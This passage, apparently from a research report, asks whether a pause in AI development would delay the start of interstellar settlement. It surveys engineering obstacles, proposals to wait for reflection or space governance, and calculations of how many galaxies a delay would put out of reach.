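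Charles Stross, a science fiction writer whom other experts recommended to Beckstead as a well-informed pessimist, made a similar point about people. In Beckstead's notes of their conversation, Stross says that today's industrial civilisation probably needs at least a billion people, including those in education, science and other supporting jobs. He found it extremely hard to see how a colony could replace it with fewer than hundreds of thousands. A ship carrying that many people would need an enormous engine. Given advanced AI or digital copies of human minds, though, Stross saw no insurmountable obstacle to settling other stars.

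Stross, the best-known sceptic, therefore agrees that advanced AI would overcome the hardest obstacle. His argument supports the view that star travel is difficult, but not the view that its start date does not depend on AI, since a pause would delay the technology he thought would make settlement feasible.

### Test flights

A probe travelling at a fifth of light speed would take about 21 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, and its signal would take another four to return. Engineers who wanted to see one design arrive before building the next would wait about 25 years for each attempt. The wait would be about 13 years at half light speed, and about eight and a half even at light speed.

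The data might also come back slowly. Starshot's designers hoped to return 100 kilobytes, enough for a small photograph, from a transmitter weighing a few grams at most. Jim Benford, who led the project's sail team for several years, writes in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) that returning that much data might take decades.

The wait for a test probe's result is probably the obstacle that intelligence can do least to shorten. Whether an AI delay also delays expansion depends on when the probe leaves. Suppose that advanced AI arrives in 2035, takes five years to build a test probe and a launcher, waits 25 years for the result and then immediately sends a craft that can found a settlement. Expansion starts in 2065. After a ten-year pause in AI, it starts in 2075, because the test can't begin until the AI has built the probe.

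Now suppose people could launch a test probe without AI in 2045. Without a pause this makes no difference, since the AI launches its own five years earlier. With the pause, the human test result reaches Earth in 2070, and the start slips by five years instead of ten, if the AI has everything else ready by then.

It is also unclear whether anyone would insist on a test. A civilisation with energy to spare could launch the settling craft and see whether it worked. If it did, expansion would have started the day the craft left, with no delay for testing. The civilisation could also test much of the design close to home. It could send a probe outward at full speed for a year, have it brake and receive its report within a few months, and it could test the replicator on an asteroid. Those trials would not cover decades of wear or unexpected conditions at the destination.

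### Where interstellar projects stand

Starshot planned to put a mothership in orbit that would release sails about four or five metres across, each carrying a tiny spacecraft. About 100 million small lasers on the ground would combine their light into one 100-gigawatt beam and push a sail for ten minutes, accelerating it at around 40,000 times Earth's gravity. The sail would then coast to Alpha Centauri, the group of three stars that includes Proxima.

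None of this has flown. Pete Worden, the project's executive director, told Scientific American that the programme was on hold. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026), Benford disputes press reports that it failed. He says that Breakthrough paused it in 2024 to restructure and seek wider support, and that its first phase met its aim of looking for fatal flaws and finding credible answers to them. He puts those answers at level 2 on the nine-level scale that engineers use for readiness, meaning that the concept is worked out but experiments have yet to confirm it.

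The two accounts also differ on how much Breakthrough spent. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose work inspired the project, estimates about $4.5 million on some thirty contracts. Benford calls that absurd for eight years' work by many people and suggests $25 million. Both estimates are far below the $100 million pledged for the largest effort yet to reach another star.

The lasers are the biggest gap. Benford says the array's size and power are about 100,000 times beyond the state of the art. Kelvin Long, a physicist who joined the project early, told Scientific American that laser power costs about $100 per watt and that this must fall to between one and five cents. The lasers for a 100-gigawatt array would cost $10 trillion at today's price and between $1 billion and $5 billion at the target price. Long expected a launch in perhaps 30 or 40 years, and Lubin thought it would take 30 to 50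 years of very hard work by a large team. Both were describing work by people, so their estimates are a poor guide to how long advanced AI would need.

Other groups have continued to work on parts of the problem. In *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (2026), researchers mounted a thin, perforated, highly reflective film on a springy support to measure directly how far laser light pushed it. They note that a real sail would have to endure about 10 gigawatts per square metre for several minutes, some seven million times the strength of sunlight at Earth. Universe Today's *Could Light Alone Get Us to Another Star?* reports that researchers at Texas A&M University have lifted and steered microscopic devices with a laser, and that they describe scaling these up to a spacecraft as a colossal challenge. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025), a review of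 the field, places laser sails at the concept and early experiment stage.

New probe designs keep appearing. *Project Setu* (2026) is a study of a two-gram probe that a 100-gigawatt array would push to a fifth of light speed. The physicist T. Marshall Eubanks and colleagues propose a swarm of similarly small craft to photograph the planet Proxima b, according to Universe Today's *Laser-Swarm Science at the Proxima Centauri System*. These probes would fly past their targets with no brakes and nothing to build with, so launching one would not start cosmic expansion.

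Heavier probes could do more, but they would travel more slowly. Benford reports that, in a system designed for the lowest cost, speed is inversely proportional to the fourth root of mass. By that rule, a 20-kilogram probe, 10,000 times heavier than Setu's, would travel at a tenth of the speed and take about two centuries to reach Proxima.

The first spacecraft deliberately aimed at another star may use solar panels and an electric thruster rather than lasers. In September 2026 a non-profit called the Fermi Explorer Mission announced that it would launch such a craft towards Alpha Centauri by the end of 2029. Both technologies already exist, and the craft would gain speed by diving repeatedly towards the Sun. A company's AI-assisted physics research system produced the route, although the physics is not new. The Brighter Side of News' *Humanity could start an 80,000-year journey to Alpha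 Centauri in 2029* gives the travel time as 73,000 to 80,000 years. Leaving for another star is therefore already within reach if it doesn't matter when the craft arrives or what it can do there.

### Costs that might stop everyone

If the obstacles were so bad that every civilisation found settlement too expensive, expansion would never begin, and an AI pause could not delay it. Landis thought the Fermi paradox was a reason to take this possibility seriously, since some unknown obstacle might explain why nobody has reached us.

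*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) reviews several arguments that the difficulty of travel would limit expansion. In one, Walters and colleagues (1980) assumed that no journey could last more than a thousand years and concluded that each civilisation could settle at most about ten other systems. Other researchers argued that growing civilisations would run out of time or lose the urge to expand.

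Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues then ran their own model, in which probes had limited speed and range, each settlement had to wait before launching again, and only some star systems were suitable. Unlike most earlier models, it also let the stars move, so a system out of reach today might drift into range later. Even under conservative assumptions about speed and launch rates, settlers filled the Milky Way in much less time than its age.

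When the researchers allowed settlements to die out in their model, the galaxy could reach a state where some systems stayed empty for long periods, and ours might be one of them. If so, the absence of visitors is weak evidence that star travel is too hard, because there could be many travellers who have not come here. The researchers also warn against explanations that require every civilisation to lose interest for ever. A prohibitive cost would not depend on what civilisations want, but it would have to be too high even for the richest civilisation at its richest, which is a demanding condition.

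The "Aurora effect" in the title of their paper is the possibility that good worlds are hard to find. The name comes from a novel in which settlers reach a planet that looks habitable but can't live there. There are 59 known star systems within 20 light years. If the only suitable one were 20 light years away, a ship traveling at a fifth of light speed would take a century to reach it, and its parts would have to last five times as long as on a trip to Proxima. A shortage of good worlds would matter mostly to human settlers, since machines that build with local rock could use nearly any system that has rock.

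### Reaching the stars without advanced AI

Beckstead's is the fullest review of whether people could reach other stars if present trends continue. He assumed no major catastrophe and no time limit, spent 36 hours on the review and interviewed four people who had thought about the question. He found no book or scientific paper arguing that interstellar colonisation is impossible. He thought strong objections would have surfaced somewhere because the topic attracts so much public interest, although it could be that only enthusiasts write books about it. He concluded that interstellar colonisation will eventually be possible.

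He also listed further obstacles for human crews and proposed an answer to each. Spinning the ship would replace gravity, and heavy shielding would stop radiation. Several generations could live and die on board if the trip outlasted a lifetime, and frozen embryos could keep a small colony from inbreeding. All of these measures add mass, and a crew of robots would need none of them.

The review gives no date. Beckstead called building a civilisation on arrival the most uncertain step, and his confidence about it rested on his intuition that AI and robotics would let machines do the work. Without advanced AI, that step again faces Stross's problem of the billion workers. People might eventually solve it, but the review gives little reason to think they would do so soon enough for the route without advanced AI to limit the effect of a pause lasting a few decades.

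Reflective Disequilibrium's *Can catch up growth take us to stars* (2012) takes a more modest approach, examining how far humanity could get with existing methods alone if poor countries adopted what rich countries already use. The post acknowledges that a halt in invention is unrealistic. The exercise is meant for people who accept that settling the galaxy is physically possible but insist that it won't happen in a million years, and it shows how much they have to explain away. The post also sets no date within the next century or two.

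A more direct argument that a pause would cause little delay is that other industries generally carry on when governments hold one back. American companies started building almost no nuclear power stations between the late 1970s and 2013, and the country still grew richer and more inventive. If AI development stopped in the same way, engineers could keep working on fusion and spacecraft, and some of the money and talent now going into AI might move to those fields.

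This is plausible for several of the obstacles. Benford hopes that demand from other industries, such as self-driving cars, will make lasers cheap. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would not restrict self-driving cars, so that demand could keep growing during the pause they propose. Benford's chart has laser prices falling far enough by the 2040s for Starshot to cost around $10 billion, but this is a target rather than a forecast.

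In the 1950s and 1960s, American engineers worked on Project Orion, a spacecraft that would be propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in 1965 that seven years and $10 million had given the project a rather firm technical basis, and that its main troubles had always been political. Fission is the best-understood way to brake at another star, and it belongs to the same nuclear industry that slowed down. Leaving other fields alone during an AI pause would not by itself make anyone pay for a starship engine.

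### What people could do during a pause

The obstacles differ in how much of the work can go ahead before advanced AI arrives.

| Obstacle | What people could do during an AI pause | Effect on the start date |
|---|---|---|
| Braking engines | Build and test fission and fusion engines | Could absorb some delay |
| Dust and gas | Fire particle beams at shields, fly fast probes near home | Could absorb a little, since the work is fairly short |
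| Long-lived parts | Run endurance trials on parts that already exist | Could absorb delay for those parts, but not for parts that AI has yet to design |
| Test flight to another star | Build a laser array and launch a flyby probe | Could absorb delay once the probe is on its way |
| Self-copying machines | Make slow progress on separate pieces | Mostly lengthens the wait after advanced AI |
| The settling craft's own journey | Nothing | Affects arrival, not the start date |

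The craft cannot leave until all its parts are ready. If the last part is the self-copying machine, or replicator, which needs advanced AI to develop it, then finishing the engine or shield early doesn't bring the launch forward, and a pause delays the launch by nearly the full length of the pause. The other obstacles can absorb much of the delay only if one of them takes longer than the replicator even after advanced AI arrives. A test flight or a long endurance trial might, because advanced AI could probably design a replicator much faster than it could age a machine by fifty years.

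Lubin's estimate of 30 to 50 years depends on a large number of dedicated people working very hard. Starshot has been on hold since 2024, so very little of that work is being done at present, with or without an AI pause.

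## The view that humanity will choose to wait before it leaves

Several writers want humanity to delay leaving the solar system until it has worked out its values or agreed on rules for space. If humanity did wait, a finished starship might sit unused for decades, and an AI pause might shorten that period without delaying the ship's departure. This depends on what would end the wait.

Most of these writers recommend restraint and do not predict it. Their proposals show what a wait might look like, but they are weak evidence that one will happen.

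### The long reflection

The best-known proposal is the long reflection, a period in which a safe humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps such as settling the galaxy. *What is existential security*, a forum post that collects passages from Ord's *The precipice* (2020), describes his sequence: humanity would first make itself safe, then reflect, and only then pursue its potential. Ord saw no need to rush because he estimated that humanity would lose only about one five-billionth of what it could reach for each year it waited.

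Ord calls the safe state existential security, in which the risk of extinction, or of another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, is low and stays low. If the risk were 1 per cent in every century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If it started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a disaster. Security therefore depends on the risk over many future centuries, and people might find it hard to tell when they had reached it and could start to reflect.

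The philosopher William MacAskill promoted the long reflection alongside Ord. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, he now treats it as one version of a broader idea. A viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future, even if nobody in it knows yet what that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can still see the use of a good education. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, advanced technology, very little risk of catastrophe, and debates in which the better arguments tend to win.

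MacAskill distrusts detailed plans for an ideal world because past utopias look terrible to us now, and he expects our descendants to think the same of ours. This is also a reason to wait before leaving, because people can correct a mistake on one planet but could not recall probes that had already carried it to millions of galaxies.

### Agreeing on rules before anyone leaves

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill also proposes limiting expansion directly, by delaying both settlement and the large-scale use of space resources. He argues that the first country or company to exploit the solar system could outgrow all the others without fighting them, because the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, and the way people first divide them could shape the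 future for a very long time.

Governments could do this with bans, a requirement for international approval, or looser norms. Some rules might take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy growing to 1 per cent of Earth's or the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. MacAskill also suggests that any new space law or treaty include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allowing it only for science. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today.

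A later proposal, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), would put a superintelligent AI on each probe leaving the solar system to stop settlers from seizing other people's territory, creating suffering on a vast scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. Physicists don't know whether the last of these is possible. If one group conquered a galaxy, others might not find out for millions of years, so punishment from a distance would come far too late. The idea comes from a supplement on space governance to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which governments postpone superintelligence by ten years.

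Forethought's researchers accept that designing the nightwatchman and its rules might delay the first probes. They want people to choose the rules after "sufficient reflection", and suggest it may be better to wait until humanity is near technological maturity and knows which dangers the nightwatchman must guard against. They expect people to see the need for these rules before any probes leave, but don't think this is guaranteed.

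Paul Christiano more firmly expects strong global coordination before anyone settles space. He imagined that people would then deliberate for ten years or more, perhaps for a generation. A commenter objected that humans deliberate so slowly that it might be quicker to start settling space first. Christiano conceded that ten years might not be realistic and that he didn't know how long biological humans would have.

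His best guess was that countries would quickly reach agreements that protected anyone who wanted more time from losing out to faster rivals. Some people would leave over the following years or decades, after making up their minds on Earth. He did not hold this view strongly, and thought it much more likely that something else would happen.

### Deudney's case against expansion

The political scientist Daniel Deudney objects to expansion itself. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that settling space would make human extinction more likely, contrary to the common hope that colonies would be a refuge. According to *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford 2022), a reply by a planetary scientist who favours space exploration, Deudney would expand space science and use satellites to check that countries keep their environmental and arms control agreements. He opposes colonies on other planets, the mining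 of moons and asteroids, and large structures in space.

Deudney fears that countries might fight over space resources, and that colonies might go to war with each other or with Earth. He also warns that whoever learned to steer asteroids away from Earth could steer one towards it, and that in the distant future settlers might evolve into beings with little in common with us, who might even wipe us out. According to Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, Deudney also worries that weapons in space make nuclear war more likely and that running space infrastructure might require an authoritarian world state.

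These fears rest on Deudney's general view that more territory and stronger machines are safe only if the institutions that restrain their use grow at the same pace. Countries have not managed this on Earth, where conditions favour it, so he thinks they are even less likely to manage it across the solar system.

Deudney writes mostly about the solar system, and a small uncrewed probe to another star would pose few of these dangers, though the preparations would pose more. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme starts by mining Mercury and surrounding the Sun with mirrors, the kind of construction Deudney wants humanity to give up. A ban on his terms could therefore stop the first launch even if it didn't mention starships. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he spends little time on what advanced AI would mean for his argument.

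Crawford agrees that a lawless rush into space would be dangerous, but he blames the lawlessness. Countries already face the risks of nuclear war and climate change without a common authority, so they need stronger institutions whether or not anyone leaves Earth. He proposes a stronger United Nations or a world space agency, and eventually a federal world government. He argues that countries able to solve these problems on Earth could also solve them in space.

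Milligan's objection is more damaging to the idea that humanity will wait. He thinks Deudney relies on countries giving up their ambitions without showing how that would happen. Milligan wishes countries had given up nuclear weapons early on, but can't see how they could have. In his view, even a tenfold increase in the danger would not make up for the lack of a political route. The same doubt applies to every proposal here that needs governments to refrain from something they can do. One country that refused to wait could start the expansion alone.

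### Three kinds of waiting rule

If humanity chooses to wait before it leaves, whether an AI pause would delay departure depends on how the wait ends. A calendar rule forbids launches until a fixed date. A countdown rule requires a wait of fixed length that begins once a launch is possible. A question rule forbids launches until people have settled certain questions, however long that takes.

None of the writers above works out what a pause would do under each rule, so the arithmetic here is this report's own, and the dates are invented. As in the earlier example, a craft is ready in 2065 without a pause and in 2075 after a ten-year pause. Without the pause, humanity waits fifty years and launches in 2115.

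If the rule forbids launches before 2115, the pause does not affect the start date. The craft is ready ten years later and waits forty years instead of fifty. A pause would have to last more than fifty years to delay the launch.

Under the countdown rule, the fifty years begin when the craft is ready. They run from 2065 to 2115 without the pause and from 2075 to 2125 with it, so the ten-year pause delays departure by ten years. The delay would be the same if the countdown were longer or if it started when advanced AI arrives.

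Under the question rule, suppose that people and AI would settle the last question in 2115 without a pause. As with engineering, whatever people settle during a pause leaves less to do afterwards. If they work half as fast as they would with advanced AI, they do five years' worth of work in a ten-year pause, and the launch takes place in 2120.

| Rule | Start date without the pause | Start date with the pause | Delay | Pass-through |
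|---|---|---|---|---|
| No launch before 2115 | 2115 | 2115 | none | 0 |
| Fifty years from the day a launch is possible | 2115 | 2125 | 10 years | 1 |
| Questions settled, with work during the pause as fast as later | 2115 | 2115 | none | 0 |
| Questions settled, with work during the pause half as fast | 2115 | 2120 | 5 years | 0.5 |
| Questions settled, with work during the pause a tenth as fast | 2115 | 2124 | 9 years | 0.9 |
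| Questions settled, with no work during the pause | 2115 | 2125 | 10 years | 1 |

Under the question rule, the formula for pass-through is the same for reflection as for engineering, so their pass-through differs only if AI speeds them up by different amounts.

### Which rule each proposal describes

The long reflection is a question rule, because it lasts until people have worked out what they want. But it comes after existential security, and Ord's definition of security leaves open whether humanity would need advanced AI to reach it. He describes the task partly as changing norms and institutions, which people could do during an AI pause. If they also needed advanced AI, for instance to defend against other new technologies, a pause would postpone both the reflection and the launch.

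Viatopia raises the same problem more sharply. MacAskill's list includes abundance and advanced technology, and advanced AI is the quickest way to get both. If serious reflection had to wait for them, a pause in AI development would delay it. MacAskill doesn't say how long this stage would last or how to tell when it is over.

MacAskill's proposals for space law combine several rules. He would like major new laws to expire unless lawmakers renew them, perhaps after 20 years. A 20-year ban that governments signed in 2030 would be a calendar rule, and it would lapse in 2050, before the craft in the example was ready. If the same ban began with an intelligence explosion, it would be a countdown rule, because an AI pause would postpone both the explosion and the end of the ban. MacAskill also suggests that a law might expire after a certain amount of computation. A pause would slow the growth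 of computing for AI, so that law would last longer too.

The clause requiring international agreement sets no date. Countries could start negotiating during a pause, which would make the clause a question rule and offset some of the delay. MacAskill's example of a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. They could set a date for the talks to begin, but a starship launch would depend on when such talks ended.

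The nightwatchman proposal contains two versions of a question rule. People could do much of the reflection on its rules before advanced AI arrived. But technological maturity would come mostly from advanced AI, so if humanity waited for maturity before leaving, a pause in AI would delay departure by nearly the length of the pause. The proposal also requires superintelligence for departure, so a ban on superintelligence alone could keep a finished ship from leaving.

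Forethought's researchers leave open how much people must decide before the first probe launches. They want the final rules to follow careful reflection, but they would also let legitimate authorities send the nightwatchmen updates. If people could correct the rules later, they might need to settle only a few of them beforehand.

Christiano's period of human deliberation would begin only after AI had transformed the world. His best guess is that people won't all wait for one another. Expansion starts with the first launch, so the start date doesn't depend on how long the slowest take to decide. The only wait that counts is the time needed to reach the protective agreements, and he expects those to come fast. If he is right, a pause in AI development would delay the start of expansion by almost the full length of the pause.

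Deudney's rule is the hardest to classify. In the sentence that Milligan quotes, Deudney calls ambitious expansion undesirable "for at least several centuries", which sounds like a calendar rule. If it meant three centuries from the book's publication, no launch could happen before 2320, and a pause of up to 255 years would not delay the launch of a craft that would otherwise be ready in 2065. Any ban on preparations in space would delay the launch further, because building could begin only when the ban ended.

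Other accounts of the book describe Deudney's position differently. Ricochet's *Daniel Deudney the Case Against Space Expansionism* presents him as wanting to improve politics and the environment on Earth first, which would be a question rule. A publisher's description on New Books Network's *Dark Skies* has him urging humanity to "fully relinquish the quest", which would leave no start date for a pause to delay. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, which is critical of the book, takes him to mean that humanity should never expand into space, or at least not for several centuries, so that human habits have time to improve.

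Only a calendar rule is certain to keep a ten-year pause from delaying the launch, and no government has proposed one for starships. If there is a one-in-five chance that governments will adopt such a rule and keep it for long enough, and there is otherwise no wait, a ten-year pause would delay the launch by eight years on average.

### Whether reflection can begin before advanced AI

Under a question rule, how long a pause delays the launch depends on how much people can settle without advanced AI. Those who expect AI to do most of the philosophy think people can settle very little without it. Philosophy needs only thinking and doesn't have to wait for experiments as science does, so AI might speed it up more than almost any other field. If advanced AI reflected a hundred times as fast as people do, a pause would delay the launch by nearly its full length.

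That assumption also removes most of the wait. Such an AI could answer in six months questions that would take people fifty years, so the ship could leave almost as soon as it was ready. A long wait makes sense only if something other than the speed of thinking delays the answer. People may want to decide for themselves, which would require them to persuade one another, bargain and vote, and AI might do little to speed that up. But they could do much the same work during a pause, so a ten-year pause would delay the launch by much less than ten years.

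This view holds only if people would use the time. MacAskill complains that officials don't seriously discuss rules for large-scale expansion, presumably because they think it almost certainly won't happen within 10 to 30 years. A pause would delay starships further and might give officials even less reason to discuss the rules. If they waited until ships were nearly ready, they would have little time left to negotiate.

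In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that people could start now by explaining to space lawyers why settlement might become easy after superintelligence. He would also like lawyers to clarify which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that governs what countries may do in space. Public discussion of larger projects could then set defaults for later negotiations. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, takes a similar but more cautious view in its profile *Space governance*. It thinks early work could make a future in space less likely to go irreversibly wrong, but that how to make an important difference is much less clear than for the other problems it recommends most highly.

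Other questions may be too hard for people alone. The space supplement to *AI 2040* proposes rules against torture and slavery in space, and says that fixing the exact limits may take serious reflection by superintelligent AI. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, an Alignment Forum announcement of the scenario, mentions the difficulty of defining exactly what counts as an unpleasant experience. People can ban the clear cases without a definition, but if governments insisted on one before any ship left, a delay to superintelligence would delay the launch by nearly as much.

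How much a pause achieves may also depend on the AI help available during it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the scenario's writers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but do think they can slow it down until the world is ready. The scenario keeps expert-level AI systems running throughout the delay. Negotiators and philosophers could use them, and might settle far more than they could during a halt at today's level of AI.

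Some of the thinking may have to come early in any case. Developers must give advanced AI some values before it can help anyone reflect on their own. Governments might also make the world safe through surveillance and policing so strict that open debate becomes difficult. A pause would give people longer to consider such choices.

Some people also worry that AI will be worse at philosophy than at engineering. Developers train AI with huge amounts of data or quick feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. An AI that was good at persuasion but poor at judging arguments could even slow philosophy down by convincing people of bad ideas. Others reply that AI systems have done fairly well at philosophy so far. If the pessimists were right, and philosophy progressed a fifth faster before advanced AI than after it, a ten-year pause would allow as much progress as twelve years with advanced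 AI. The launch would then be in 2113, two years earlier than without the pause.

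## The view that the start date hardly matters

Someone can accept that a two-year AI pause would delay the first launch by nearly two years and still think the delay hardly matters. A ship leaving in 2067 could reach almost every galaxy that a ship leaving in 2065 could, and the stars there would still have billions of years left to burn. Toby Ord has calculated the loss from a later start, which is tiny as a share of the whole but enormous in absolute terms. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to judge the delay by the relative or the absolute loss.

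### Why galaxies slip out of reach

The affectable universe is the region that something leaving Earth now at light speed could ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years. Space is expanding, so light on its way to a distant galaxy has to cross a gap that grows while it travels. Observations suggest that the expansion is speeding up, driven by dark energy, an unexplained form of energy that fills space. Ord expects the distances between far-apart galaxies to end up doubling every 12 billion years. Beyond the edge of the affectable universe, the gap grows too fast for light ever to close it. If the expansion were slowing down, light would eventually reach those galaxies too.

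Measured in today's distances, a signal sent next year will end up about one light year short of where a signal sent this year will. The radius of the reachable region, about 16.5 billion light years, therefore shrinks by about one light year a year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the region loses about one part in 5.5 billion of its volume each year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. He calculates that the region holds 17.5 billion galaxies, rounds this to 20 billion because the count is uncertain, and concludes that about three galaxies become unreachable each year. Armstrong's older estimate was slightly more than one a year.

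We can still see a galaxy after it moves out of reach, because its old light keeps arriving, but nothing that leaves Earth afterwards can get there. More than 95 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe are already out of reach. The nearest ones will stay within reach, because gravity holds together the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, including the Milky Way, while space expands around them.

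| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 0.00000002% |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

The last row leaves only the Local Group. It would take about 50 million years to lose 1 per cent.

These shares are much the same for slower ships, down to about 2 per cent of light speed, but slower ships can reach fewer galaxies. At a tenth of light speed, a ship could reach a tenth of the distance and so a thousandth of the volume, which contains about 20 million galaxies. Delay would then put roughly one galaxy out of reach every 300 years.

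Delay also wastes starlight, the loss Bostrom counted in 2003. A star like the Sun burns for about ten billion years, so a year's delay wastes about one part in ten billion of its light, equivalent to about one part in 15 trillion of its mass. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass over their whole lives. Matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, so a civilisation that could collect that light would lose little by missing the starlight.

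Such a civilisation might also have little reason to use its energy soon. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that a civilisation that waited 500 billion years could do up to a trillion times as much computing with the same energy, though hardware might not work at such low temperatures.

### Why a faster ship can beat an earlier one

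If ships keep improving, a later crew may overtake one that leaves early. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this an incentive trap, because everyone may keep putting off the journey. He also shows that there is a best time to leave, since waiting another year leads to an earlier arrival only if the faster ship shortens the journey by more than a year. If speed grows by a fixed percentage each year, the best time to leave comes when the journey length in years equals one divided by the annual growth rate.

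Kennedy applied this to Barnard's Star, six light years away. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that, with growth of 1.4 per cent a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, for a journey of 145 years. That journey time is consistent with ship speed growing by about 0.7 per cent a year, half the growth rate, presumably because the growth is in available energy and speed rises with the square root of energy. By the same arithmetic, a ship that left today would take about 12,000 years.

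Waiting makes less sense once ships are fast. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017), the astrophysicist René Heller asks whether a civilisation that could send a sail to Alpha Centauri in 20 years should wait for a better one. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), he finds that waiting is no longer worthwhile above a certain speed. By Kennedy's rule, when the journey takes 20 years, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it makes the ship about 5 per cent faster.

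Sandberg gives a condition that works for any distance. Suppose one ship leaves now at speed *v*₁ and another leaves *d* years later at a higher speed *v*₂. The later ship arrives first if

*L* (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*

where *L* is the distance in light years and the speeds are shares of light speed. For Proxima, a ship travelling at a fifth of light speed instead of a tenth would save 21 years, so waiting for it pays if the wait is shorter than that.

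Over a billion light years, the same doubling of speed would be worth a wait of five billion years, leaving aside the expansion of space. Even an increase from 50 to 50.05 per cent of light speed would shorten the trip by two million years. Armstrong concluded that a civilisation should take its time and then travel very fast. He thought waiting a million years to travel 0.1 per cent faster would be worthwhile for all but the nearest galaxies.

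Most of the reachable galaxies are far away, because the average point in a sphere lies three-quarters of the way to its edge. A small gain in speed therefore makes up for a long delay. A ship travelling at half the speed of light could leave a year late and still reach just as far if it went about one centimetre per second faster.

The way a probe travels can matter even more than its launch speed. The expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light would get 86 per cent further if it stopped every billion years to speed up again, so it could reach more than six times the volume.

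Leaving early can also make later ships faster. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away at 83 per cent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group can reach only 55 per cent of light speed and would take 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a final dash, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to spend between seven and forty years gathering resources. A civilisation following this plan would launch its first settling craft early and its long-range probes later.

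### Faster ships may also have to wait for AI

The wait calculation compares leaving now with leaving later in a faster ship, and it assumes that technology keeps improving in the meantime. If faster ships also depend on advanced AI, an AI pause postpones them too, so the calculation doesn't show that a pause does no harm.

Suppose advanced AI has a ship ready in 2065 that travels at a tenth of light speed, and another ready in 2075 that is twice as fast. The slow ship would reach Proxima in 2107 and the fast one in 2096. If a pause delays both launches by ten years, the fast ship arrives in 2106, so the pause delays the first arrival by ten years without making the ship any faster. The fast ship arrives first with or without the pause, so the date of the first arrival depends only on when the fast ship is ready.

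Centauri Dreams quotes Kennedy's warning against putting off a departure in the hope of a breakthrough. He thought a discovery in one field was unlikely to push overall growth far from its trend, but many people expect advanced AI to do so. If Kennedy is right about AI as well, ships would improve at about the old rate with or without a pause, so a pause would barely delay expansion. If he is wrong, fast ships would come soon after advanced AI, and a pause would delay them by about as long as it delayed the AI.

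### What a two-year pause would cost

If a pause makes advanced AI arrive two years later, and advanced AI does the work needed for a launch ten times as fast as people do, then pass-through is 0.9 and the launch slips by 1.8 years. At a loss of one part in 5 billion of the affectable universe per year, the total loss is 3.6 parts in 10 billion.

At three galaxies a year, that is about five galaxies. Multiplying Ord's share by his 20 billion galaxies gives seven, because he rounded both figures up. His unrounded figures give between five and six.

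The same delay looks very different when measured in lives. On Bostrom's lower count, which includes only biological humans in our own supercluster, a delay of 1.8 years means about 2 × 10^21 fewer lives, or more than 200 billion for every person alive today. But if the supercluster stayed settled for ten billion years, about 10^31 people would live there in total, so the delay would reduce that number by about two parts in ten billion.

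The absolute number of lost lives matters most to someone who thinks a pause would have no long-run effect except a later start. If all future lives count equally and the pause brings no lasting benefit, the lost lives are a strong reason to oppose it.

If a pause might change how the future goes, the relevant measure of the delay is the share of reachable galaxies lost. Ord notes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a successful launch, or what civilisation achieved in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, a two-year pause would make up for its cosmic delay if it cut the risk of losing everything by 3.6 parts in 10 billion. Cutting that risk by one in a million would bring a gain about 2,800 times the loss from delay. Raising it by one in a million, for instance by leaving AI to more reckless developers, would do about 2,800 times as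 much harm as the delay. In either case, the launch date would hardly affect the decision.

A year's delay can mean many lives lost and still matter little compared with extinction, because the loss does not grow with the length of the future. In a forum comment, *That's an interesting and unusual argument for progress*, Ord explains that the value of an extra year depends on how much a civilisation has at any one time. A civilisation spread over billions of billions of worlds would gain a great deal from one more year, but the gain would be no larger if the civilisation lasted ten times as long, whereas preventing its extinction would be worth ten times as much. Ord develops the argument in *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, which says that the expected value of reducing existential risk grows in proportion to humanity's whole potential.

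*On progress and prosperity* (Christiano 2014) gives a different reason for thinking that speed matters little. As Ord summarises it, Christiano expects the quality of life to level off eventually, so faster progress would bring people to the same level sooner but have little effect on the very long run.

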